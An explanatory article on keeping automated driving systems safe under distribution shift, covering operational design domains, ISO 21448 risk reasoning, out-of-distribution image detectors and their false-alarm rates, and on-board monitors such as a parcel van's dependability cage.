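# Monitoring distribution shift as a continuing condition for deploying automated driving

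## What a safety case for driverless cars assumes about the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver watching. The task includes steering, controlling speed, observing the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. A level 3 system still needs a person who can take over on request. When a level 4 system cannot continue a trip, it must itself bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state that reduces the danger. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are level 4 systems and drive only under limited conditions.

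Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization's standard 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". They can concern place, time, weather or the car itself, such as its speed or the range of its sensors. A developer might specify city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. The approved scope of operation is the part of the ODD in which the operator currently lets its cars drive. It may be smaller than the full ODD, and the operator can narrow it within hours.

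An ODD is an incomplete description of the road. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that experts usually write the ODD early in development. At that stage it is often easy to state the range of a single quantity, but harder to state how several quantities interact. They give weather as an example of a process too complex to specify beforehand. They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead, but they tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation problem, not on cars.

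A developer who wants to put cars on the road without drivers has to argue that they are safe enough. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the safety case the most widely used way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. One branch might use track tests, simulations and logged night-time miles to support the claim that the cars yield to pedestrians at night. This definition of a safety case is close to the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that UL 4600 leaves the author of the safety case to define what "safe" means. The "given conditions" matter just as much, because they bring assumptions about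 the road into the argument.

### Hazards in a car that is not broken

Car makers have long treated safety mainly as a matter of faults, such as a failed sensor, a program crash or an unresponsive brake. ISO 26262 covers these faults, and Koopman and Widen observe that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. An automated driving system (ADS) undermines that assumption because it can misread the street even when its cameras work to specification and its software runs without error.

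ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with this second source of danger. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. An uncommon road sign that developers left out of the specification, and that the system therefore cannot process properly, is an example of the first kind, and a sensor with too short a range is an example of the second.

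A functional insufficiency can stay dormant for millions of miles until a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception software, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi in service that was following an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi tracked the front half of the bus, discarded the rear half and drove into it. Articulated buses are common in cities, and this one triggered a weakness in tracking that shorter vehicles would not have exposed.

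Hazardous behaviour is harder to monitor because it does not always lead to harm. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) describe a car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors detect the ice poorly, so the car keeps its normal distance when it should drop back. The short distance becomes dangerous only if the ice falls, and even then emergency braking may prevent a collision. A fleet could therefore follow hundreds of icy trucks too closely before one of its cars crashed. Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on the term. They define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

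ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they produce hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, set out what the standard expects for the resulting four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | No reduction needed | Evaluate the risk explicitly; change the function until the risk is acceptable |
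| Unknown | No reduction needed | Show by statistics-based testing that the remaining risk is low enough |

Unknown hazardous scenarios tie a safety case most closely to a particular time and place. Nobody can list them, so the developer drives and simulates a large sample of traffic and infers from the results that few remain. The inference holds for traffic like the sample. A scenario can also change groups after release. For example, a new traffic rule can immediately make a familiar, harmless manoeuvre hazardous.

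The standard allows for this. Its 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, and Reichenbächer and colleagues report that this clause requires the developer to define a field monitoring process before release. Developers may need to re-evaluate the risk if new triggering conditions are discovered or if assumptions about the environment or traffic regulations change. But Koopman and Widen read the standard as presuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment, and they doubt that definitions based on that presumption fit a car that drives itself in an open world.

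### Three ways the road can shift

Distribution shift is a change in the situations a system encounters, or in what those situations require of it, relative to the data used to train and test it. Let *x* be the sensor input and *y* the correct interpretation of it or response to it. Then p(x) describes how often the system receives each kind of input, and p(y|x) describes which interpretation or response is correct for a given input.

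Familiar conditions can become more or less frequent, so that p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift, and their examples include more fog than the designers anticipated. An operator can also cause such a shift by expanding from quiet suburbs into a city centre, where double-parked vans are common. A drop in a condition's frequency doesn't by itself add to the risk from that condition, but it gives the operator fewer chances to notice that its cars have become worse at handling it.

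New objects or scenes can appear, such as a type of delivery robot that did not exist when the developers collected their data. This roughly matches what Hodge and colleagues call a label shift, which they illustrate with a class that was absent before. There is no sharp line between a new scene and a change in how often a known scene occurs. Night is a new scene for a vision model trained only on daytime images, but it is a known scene that has become more common if the training data included a few night images.

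Finally, the correct response to the same scene can change. Suppose a city bans right turns on red. The lights, lanes and crossings look the same as before, so p(x) is unchanged, but p(y|x) has changed because a car turning right must now wait at a red light. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift. A car can still turn right on red with complete confidence, because every image it receives matches its training data.

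### Exposure and mishandling

A simple formula shows what each of these changes does to risk:

R = Σ p(c) × r(c), summed over all conditions c

Here p(c) is the exposure, or how often the fleet meets condition c, and r(c) is the chance that a car mishandles an encounter with c. If p(c) is in encounters per mile, R is the number of mishandled encounters per mile.

In an invented example, a fleet meets some condition once per 100,000 miles and mishandles it 1 time in 50, so it fails once per 5 million miles. If the condition becomes ten times as common, the fleet fails once per 500,000 miles. If the condition stays as rare as before but the fleet mishandles it 1 time in 5, the result is the same. For a fleet that drives a million miles a week, either change raises failures from one every five weeks to two a week.

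The formula simplifies published calculations. For each triggering condition, Putze and colleagues multiply its probability by the chances of hazardous behaviour given that condition, of a hazardous event and of harm, then add up the products. The sum is an upper limit because conditions such as fog and roadworks can coincide, and it then counts some failures twice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise starts from the rate of a scenario and the probability of the behaviour within it, and continues to collision and injury. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) weights the probability of a crash by its consequences as well as by exposure. The short formula mainly leaves out severity, so it counts brushing a traffic cone and hitting a cyclist as one failure each.

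The formula also shows how an accurate test record can stop supporting a safety claim when exposure changes. An annex to ISO 21448, which Putze and colleagues discuss, derives the amount of driving needed to support a claimed failure rate as −ln(1 − α) divided by the rate, where α is the desired confidence. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so to support one failure per 5 million miles, the invented fleet would need about 15 million miles without a failure of this kind. In that distance it would meet the condition about 150 times. If exposure then rises tenfold, those 150 encounters without a failure still support a mishandling rate of at most about 1 in 50, but that now means up to one failure per 500,000 miles, ten times the rate in the safety case.

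A runtime monitor checks, while the car drives, whether conditions, inputs or outputs are still within accepted limits. Which distribution shifts it can detect depends on which of these it checks. A monitor that examines only inputs can detect some shifts but not others.

| Change on the road | Effect in the formula | What a monitor of inputs could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fog becomes ten times as common | p rises; r stays the same | Nothing odd in any single image; the rise shows only in a count over many trips |
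| A new type of delivery robot appears | A new condition enters the sum, with r unknown | The unfamiliar image, if the monitor is sensitive enough |
| A city bans right turns on red | r rises; p stays the same | Nothing, because the images have not changed |

In the invented example, an input monitor could reveal the tenfold rise in exposure if it recognised the condition and someone counted how often it occurred. It could reveal the tenfold rise in the mishandling rate only if the cause were visible in the inputs, such as a dirty lens or an altered vehicle shape. If the cause were a new rule or a flawed software update, someone would have to examine what the cars did.

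Exposure also depends partly on the operator's choices. Putze and colleagues criticise the ISO annex for treating such probabilities as known from field data and independent of the system, when the choice of route affects them. For example, a car that takes highways more often will end up behind more trucks. An operator can therefore bring p close to zero the same day by closing an area or parking the fleet in bad weather, whereas lowering r usually takes engineering work and new tests.

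### Outside the ODD, or unforeseen within it

A car can get into trouble by leaving its operational design domain (ODD) or by meeting something inside it that its developers did not prepare the car for. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Choices made during training can also cause a model to miss a sign for which there was enough data.

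Leaving the ODD is in principle the easier problem, since the limits are written down and a component can compare current conditions with them. In older fields a person often made this comparison, such as a pilot who stays on the ground in a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous car has to enforce its own limits. It should refuse to start a trip outside the ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice.

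Comparing the car's situation with the written limits will not catch the rare European sign or the articulated bus. In both cases the place, speed and weather are all permitted, but the car's training barely covered the situation. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may help, which is why researchers speak of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as well as the ODD. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, but an input can be outside the training distribution while the car is well within its ODD.

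### Why approval should depend on monitoring

The case for treating monitoring as a continuing condition of approval can be set out in steps.

1. A safety case supports the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given environment, and an approval relies on that claim.
2. The evidence comes from a sample of driving. It supports the claim only where exposure and mishandling rates stay close to those in the sample.
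3. Both can change after approval, even if nobody touches the car.
4. Such a change can push the risk past the level that the approval accepted.
5. Evidence from before the approval cannot reveal a change that came after it. Observation during operation can.
6. So the approval keeps its justification only while someone observes the cars and the road and finds that the assumptions still hold. If they fail, the operator should restrict the fleet or withdraw it.

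Hodge and colleagues reach much the same position from an engineering perspective. They want the system to log violations of its safety requirements during operation, because these would invalidate the safety case. They also want the safety case to include evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its deployment.

Showing that a change on the road makes the risk excessive requires numbers. If a condition accounts for 1% of a fleet's total risk, a tenfold rise in exposure to it raises the total by only 9%, which a developer who left a reasonable margin can absorb. The argument therefore supports limits on particular assumptions, but not stopping the cars whenever something on the road looks different.

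Setting those limits requires a record of what the developer originally assumed, and ISO 21448 does not guarantee one. Putze and colleagues found that none of its clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing insufficiencies or planning validation requires anyone to quantify risk, so a purely qualitative safety case can comply. An operator with such a case may have no figure for p or r to compare with this month's driving, which is probably the argument's weakest point in practice.

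The case for continued monitoring is stronger for automated cars than for human drivers, because a fleet on common software can repeat the same error at a new junction with every car that passes, whereas a person who misreads the junction is only one driver. One could still object that society doesn't require such monitoring of people. A driver who passed the test decades ago has since met new signs, new rules and new kinds of vehicle without another examination, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the types of mistakes they list for automated cars. But licensing does include some monitoring of people, since authorities can suspend a licence after repeated offences.

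A more serious objection is that if the cars crash less than people do overall, taking them off the road because of one weakness may send their passengers back to more dangerous vehicles. Koopman and Widen think an overall comparison with human drivers is a poor sole criterion, in part because a fair baseline is hard to establish. Still, the objection is a good reason to prefer a narrow restriction when the operator can isolate the condition that causes the trouble. Withdrawing the cars makes more sense when nobody can tell which conditions the weakness affects.

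Monitoring happens in the car, across the fleet and at the regulator. The car can react within seconds, but it can use only its own inputs and outputs. The operator can compare thousands of trips and count encounters and failures, which makes the fleet the natural place to estimate p and r. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that much of this information can come only from customers' vehicles, within limits set by storage, transmission capacity and privacy.

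A regulator works more slowly and usually with less data, but it can hear from people the cars have affected, which mattered in San Francisco. According to Koopman and Widen, the city's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a count that later rose to 74. In many of these, a car had immobilised itself to avoid the risk of a crash and blocked a fire engine without making any dangerous movement.

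## Image detectors that compare the road with the training data

When a car's perception software labels a shape at the kerb as a rubbish bin, nobody is there to confirm the label. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators watch for changes in the inputs as a stand-in for falling accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does this for camera images by measuring how closely each one resembles the images used to train the perception software and raising an alarm when the resemblance is too weak.

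*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such detectors work on street scenes. The detectors use only the camera image, so a developer could add one to perception software even if the supplier keeps its internals secret. They judge the image as a whole. Other methods mark individual pixels that look strange, but Keser and colleagues argue that these raise too many false alarms, because one wrongly marked pixel among millions is enough to trigger an alarm.

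### From a camera image to a score

The detector starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, here a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The detector compares these vectors rather than raw pixels because two photographs of the same street taken a metre apart differ in almost every pixel. Keser and colleagues took their encoders from four vision foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very large image collections. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, Grounding DINO learned to find the objects that a text describes, and DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

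The method has four steps.

1. Encode every image in the perception software's training set, which gives the vectors f₁ to fₙ.
2. Fit a model of how these vectors are distributed, so that it is clear which regions are crowded and which are empty.
3. Encode a new image x as a vector f and compute a score c(x), which is high if f lies where training vectors are common.
4. Raise an alarm if c(x) does not exceed a threshold t.

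Developers can fit the model without examples of fog, fallen cargo or whatever else the detector should find, which matters because they can't collect examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet. A few shifted images do help to set the threshold.

Keser and colleagues compared five ways of carrying out steps 2 and 3. The simplest is to average the similarity between the new vector and every training vector:

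c(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(f, fᵢ), where cos(f, fᵢ) = f·fᵢ / (‖f‖ ‖fᵢ‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This calculation takes longer as the training set grows, so they also tried a shortcut that compares f once with the mean training vector f̄, so that c(x) = cos(f, f̄). The shortcut is fast, but it treats the training data as a single cluster, and the mean of a data set of narrow lanes and wide boulevards may resemble neither.

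A one-class support vector machine instead draws a boundary around the training data:

c(x) = w·φ(f) − ρ

Here φ maps the vector into a space with more dimensions. In that space, w sets the direction of a dividing plane and ρ sets its distance from the origin. Fitting moves the plane as far from the origin as possible while keeping most training images on the far side. A parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many may fall on the wrong side.

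A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as K overlapping clouds and gives a genuine density:

c(x) = log Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Cₖ), summed over the clouds k = 1 to K

Each cloud has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ that describes its shape. A single cloud in 768 dimensions has about 296,000 parameters, so adding clouds can easily overfit the data. Keser and colleagues chose the number of clouds, K, with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

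The most flexible option is a normalizing flow. It learns a reversible transformation g that reshapes the training vectors into a standard bell curve N(0, I), where density is easy to calculate:

p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) × |det J(f)|

The determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of g, corrects for how g stretches and squeezes space. To make this determinant easy to compute, each layer splits the vector into halves a and b, leaves a unchanged and changes b to b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are small neural networks. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the outputs of s.

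### What the detectors caught and missed

The main training set was Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 German cities, and images from its validation split represented normal driving. For unfamiliar objects, Keser and colleagues used Lost and Found, which shows real road hazards such as cargo on similar German streets, and Cityscapes images with artificial objects painted in. For changed conditions, they used Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, lens flare or rain, and ACDC, which pairs real images in fog, snow, rain and darkness with clear views of the same places. In the ACDC tests, the clear views represented normal driving. Images from India combined new objects with new surroundings.

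The researchers reported two main measures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen normal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen shifted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

The other measure, FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate), is the share of shifted images that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. This threshold fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. The name can mislead because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is a shifted image that the detector misses.

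A detector can have the same AUROC on two datasets but miss many more shifted images in one of them. With a Gaussian mixture, one version of CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both Lost and Found and the painted-in objects, but it missed 23% of the shifted images in the first set and 53% in the second.

The table gives the percentage of shifted images missed by three of the encoders, each with a normalizing flow.

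| Shift | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 16 | 37 | 54 |
| Painted-in objects | 2 | 43 | 63 |
| Light synthetic fog | 36 | 67 | 88 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0 | 21 | 70 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5 | 47 | 80 |
| Synthetic rain on the lens | 0 | 4 | 37 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 59 |
| Real night | 2 | 23 | 39 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 67 |
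| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 38 |
| Indian roads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grounding DINO did best overall, but only with the right density model. With a Gaussian mixture, it missed 58% of the painted-in objects instead of 2%. DINOv2 did poorly even though its training data included Cityscapes and ACDC, so earlier exposure to the test images does not explain the other models' good results.

Results for rain depend heavily on what the data set contains. The synthetic images have drops on the lens that blur part of the picture, while the real ones mostly show wet roads and leftover moisture. Grounding DINO missed about a third of the real images. Light fog was even harder to detect, which is a problem for a warning system because fog often thickens gradually and a warning would be most useful at the start.

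Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform older methods, and most of their figures support this. On Lost and Found, a popular detector called Energy, which uses the perception network's outputs, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. But GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, missed only 6% of the images with dense fog and none of those with synthetic rain. And with the same ResNet-50 architecture, CLIP's encoder was worse at detecting dense fog than one trained on ImageNet, an older and smaller image collection. The advantage of foundation models is most convincing for new objects. With the Swin-B architecture and a normalizing flow, the ImageNet encoder missed 53% of the painted-in objects, while Grounding DINO missed 2%.

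The best encoder was also the slowest. It processed about 16 full-resolution images a second on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, compared with 64 for the fastest version of CLIP. A car could skip frames or shrink the images to save time, though shrinking them would presumably make small objects harder to detect.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector that scores 10 frames a second raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. It scores 36,000 images an hour, and even if all of them are normal, 5% fall below the threshold, which makes 1,800 false alarms.

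Suppose now that 1 frame in 10,000 is truly shifted and that the detector catches 95% of those, which is better than Grounding DINO managed on real road hazards. An average hour then contains:

- 3.6 shifted frames, of which the detector catches about 3.4
- 35,996 normal frames, of which it flags about 1,800

Only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct (3.4 of some 1,803). Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only 0.2 correct alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to roughly 1 in 10,500.

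Cityscapes is far too small to show that a detector is that good. Under the ISO annex's rule for failure rates, a developer who wants 95% confidence in a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 needs to test the detector on about 30,000 independent normal images without a single false alarm. The Cityscapes validation images also come from the same project as its training images, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms in ordinary traffic than on the benchmark.

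The result depends heavily on how common the shift is. If a tenth of the frames in an hour show fog, about 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If an operator moves its cars to a country with different streets, nearly every frame is shifted and nearly every alarm is correct. The Indian images are such a case, and all three encoders in the table flagged every one of them. A detector of this quality can therefore show that cars have entered a new environment, but it can't by itself pick out a rare event such as a mattress on a motorway.

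### Why ten frames are not ten witnesses

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. Suppose the car reacts only if at least five of the ten frames in a second fall below the threshold. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of a false alarm in a normal second would be about 0.00006. False alarms would fall from 1,800 an hour to about one every four hours, and the detector would miss only about three in a million shifts that lasted the whole second.

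But consecutive frames aren't independent. A car at 36 km/h moves only one metre between them, so if a mural on a wall produces an unusual encoding in one frame, it will do so in the next nine as well. In the extreme case, all ten frames in a second get the same result and the five-of-ten rule has no effect. Then 5% of the 3,600 seconds in an hour produce a false alarm, or 180 an hour. The true rate lies between one false alarm every four hours and 180 an hour, and it can only be measured from recorded driving.

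The same limit applies to a detector that averages scores instead of counting votes. If the score of one frame has variance σ² and any two of the n frames have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, averaging ten frames cuts the variance to a tenth of its single-frame value. If ρ = 0.8, an assumed but plausible value for neighbouring frames, the variance falls only to 82%, so the ten frames carry about as much information as 1.2 independent frames. Adding more frames with the same correlation barely helps, because the variance never falls below ρσ².

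Frames become less correlated as the car moves, so frames several seconds apart provide more information than adjacent ones. A detector can wait five seconds to identify fog that lasts half an hour, but not an object 30 metres ahead.

Hodge and colleagues describe a more formal way of combining evidence. The detector makes several predictions on sliding windows of data and merges them with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln(p) over the individual p-values. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least that unusual in normal data. The textbook version assumes independent results, so ten nearly identical frames with a p-value of 0.05 each would yield a combined value of about 7 in a million, although the car had seen only one mildly unusual scene. A developer using the method on video would have to calibrate it on sequences of normal driving.

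### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

So far, an alarm has counted as "correct" if the image had truly shifted. But a monitor is meant to prevent harm, and novelty is only loosely connected with harm. A bus with a new advertisement may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to recognise as a bus. The software can also make a mistake in a scene that looks entirely ordinary.

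Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as meaning "safe", and point out that autonomous systems can handle unknown situations safely. They also note that an object may belong to a completely new category yet share its texture or shape with familiar ones, so a detector that relies on those features will overlook it.

Keser and colleagues tested whether their score is related to errors. They took three networks that divide an image into road, cars, people and so on, trained them on German streets and ran them on Indian ones. Then they discarded the images that looked least like the training data. For one network, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the categories, rose from 43.6% on all images to 49.4% on the quarter most like the training data. For the other two, it rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

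The score therefore carries some information about errors, since discarding images at random would have changed little. But the researchers discarded three quarters of the images to gain only 6 points, and many of the discarded images must have been about as easy as those they kept.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put the objection to a more direct test. Their application is aviation, where a network has to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, but the question is the same. They divide runtime monitors by what each one checks:

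- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is being used within its specified limits, often with the help of other sensors.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without regard to what the network makes of it.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs that it is making a mistake.

Under this classification, many methods that researchers call OOD detectors belong to the OMS group, including Energy and several other older methods in the driving benchmark. Keser and colleagues showed that these methods are often bad at recognising unfamiliar images. That result doesn't show how well they recognise the network's mistakes, which Dario and colleagues consider the proper test for them.

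Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. Their ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. The OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output for correct runway detections, enclosed those values in boxes, and flagged detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

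The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that was not there. They used three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. Without a monitor, the network erred on 20.2% of the images.

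| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the most informative. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, and 21% of those contained an error. Among all images the proportion was 20%, so the monitor did hardly better than random rejection. The OMS monitor did nearly twice as well as chance. All three together caught about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they rejected 41% of the images to do so. The images with errors that they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number at random.

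The objection holds on ordinary images. It looks weaker in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with noise, blur, fog or excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network erred on 82% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected all of those, whereas the OMS monitor caught errors in fewer than 5% of the images. The researchers attribute this to the OMS monitor's dependence on the network, since a disturbance that disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor.

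Even on degraded images, the OOD monitor was often poor at identifying the network's errors. Under the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network handled 68% of them correctly. Under a medium level of frosted blur, it did worse than chance: the network made errors in 31% of the rejected images and 39% of all images. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for degraded images because such conditions are rare, but they consider the overall loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems.

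It is uncertain how far these results apply to cars, because the runway images were synthetic and four simple image properties describe an image much more crudely than a foundation model's features do. A better encoder might separate harmless novelty from harmful novelty better, but the basic difficulty would remain, because an OOD monitor does not measure how well the perception network performs on the images it receives.

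### What a detector can add to a safety case

Hodge and colleagues note that the safety case assumed the intended domain, so it cannot guarantee that the software will cope with an unfamiliar situation, even if the software does cope. This partly answers the objection. By this standard, some of the "availability cost" in the runway experiment isn't an error. An aircraft that rolls by 15 degrees has left its specified limits, and a monitor should report this whether or not the network found the runway.

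An OOD detector therefore supports the claim that the present image resembles those on which the developer built and tested the software, which is narrower than the claim that the car is safe at this moment. The narrower claim is useful as one premise alongside evidence about how well the software performs on such images and what the car does after an alarm. Keser and colleagues did not address what the car does after an alarm, since their filtering test assumed that a perfectly reliable backup took over whenever the detector rejected an image.

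Much of the benefit of OOD detection may come before the cars drive. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers can use it to look for gaps in the training data, find parts of the ODD where a model performs badly and decide whether software is ready for release. If the training data covers part of the ODD poorly, the developer can collect more data or exclude that part. False alarms do little harm at this stage, because they take up an engineer's time but don't stop traffic.

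A car in service can send engineers the ten images from each day that differ most from the training data, without needing a threshold. The engineers can look through them for new kinds of vehicle or changed road markings, add useful images to the training set and revise the operational design domain (ODD) if necessary.

If a developer wants the detector to influence driving, Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Given the alarm calculation, it would make sense to state the limit per hour of driving and test it on continuous video. The requirement should also name the shifts that matter, because a single average would hide the difference between dense fog, which the best detector always caught, and light fog, which it missed more than a third of the time.

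The developer has to update such a test when the training data changes. Hodge and colleagues note that an alarm may lead the developer to retrain the perception software and the detector and to revise the safety case. Once the training set includes foggy streets, fog should no longer count as unfamiliar, so the developer has to refit the density model, set a new threshold and measure the false alarms and misses again.

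## On-board checks of operating conditions that restrict the car

An image detector scores how familiar a scene looks, whereas a monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) compares a measured condition with a written limit. The developer first has to turn the ODD's words into numbers. A car can't apply a rule against driving in heavy rain until its developer decides how much rain is heavy and how the car will measure it.

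*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it drives itself to a free space. The paper gives each condition a unit and divides it into bands. The table uses the paper's bands for rain, fog and light, and adds two other conditions a car would need to check.

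| Condition in words | What the car could measure | How the value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Rainfall of 0.77 cm an hour or more | A windscreen sensor also responds to spray from a lorry |
| Fog | Visibility, in bands that begin at 0, 60, 244, 805 and 1,610 m | An estimate based on contrast is poor where the road offers little to look at |
| Weak vehicle lighting | Less than 50 lux | The light may be weaker where a pedestrian is standing |
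| Road type | Position on a stored map | The map may be out of date |
| Blocked camera | Sharpness of the image | A blank wall also gives an image with few edges |

Setting a separate limit for each operating condition doesn't account for combinations. A wet road may be acceptable at 30 km/h but not at 60. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to learn combined limits from simulated drives, but an engineer would have to review the resulting rules because some contradict each other. One rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h for a certain range of light, fog and sun angle, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same range if the rain value is at most 1.84.

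Christensen and colleagues use a single membership score instead of separate limits. The score is high near conditions already recorded as acceptable. They set its threshold on held-out data so that the monitor wrongly excludes only a chosen share of acceptable conditions. The developer must then justify that share, much as they would justify the false alarm rate of an image detector.

### Margins and delay

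A limit also has to leave the car time to respond. A car at speed v travels vτ metres during the delay τ between a change on the road and the start of braking, then v²/(2a) metres while it brakes at a deceleration of a. It can stop within the visible distance d, with m metres to spare, if

vτ + v²/(2a) + m ≤ d

With a visibility of 60 m, a margin of 10 m and braking at 4 m/s², a car can safely drive at up to 65 km/h if the delay before braking is half a second, but only 54 km/h if it is 1.5 seconds. A slow monitor therefore lowers the safe speed even if its measurements are perfect.

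Averaging several measurements reduces false alarms but adds delay. Suppose a car has to be off the road before visibility falls below 244 m, and visibility is dropping by 5 m every second. A monitor that averages the last ten seconds lags by five seconds, so its reading is 25 m too high. If the car needs another 15 seconds to pull over, visibility falls by a further 75 m. The car must therefore start pulling over when the reading is 344 m, 100 m above the limit. The threshold for resuming driving should be higher still, or the car will keep stopping and starting as patches of fog drift past.

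### A parcel van with two checks

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology built a monitor of this general kind for VanAssist, a German parcel delivery project that ran from 2018 to 2021. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a van that follows a postman from one meeting point to the next. The monitor enforces two requirements: the van must not hit a static obstacle, and it may drive only while its camera images are valid.

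For the first requirement, the monitor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering angle. The zone covers the braking path plus a fixed margin, and grows with speed. If lidar, which measures distance with laser light, finds an obstacle inside the zone, the van makes an emergency stop. For the second, the monitor measures the sharpness of each camera image and rejects any image below a threshold.

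The van has five driving modes: fully autonomous, limited autonomous, manual driving by a remote operator, manual driving from inside the van, and emergency stop. Only a safety driver can switch the van out of emergency stop, even if it stopped for a group of children who have since left the road.

The researchers tried parts of this scenario with a 1:8 model car indoors and with a full-size vehicle on a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the full-size vehicle towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the system until it always stopped at least a metre short. They also filtered out false lidar points that would have caused unnecessary stops. They tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens.

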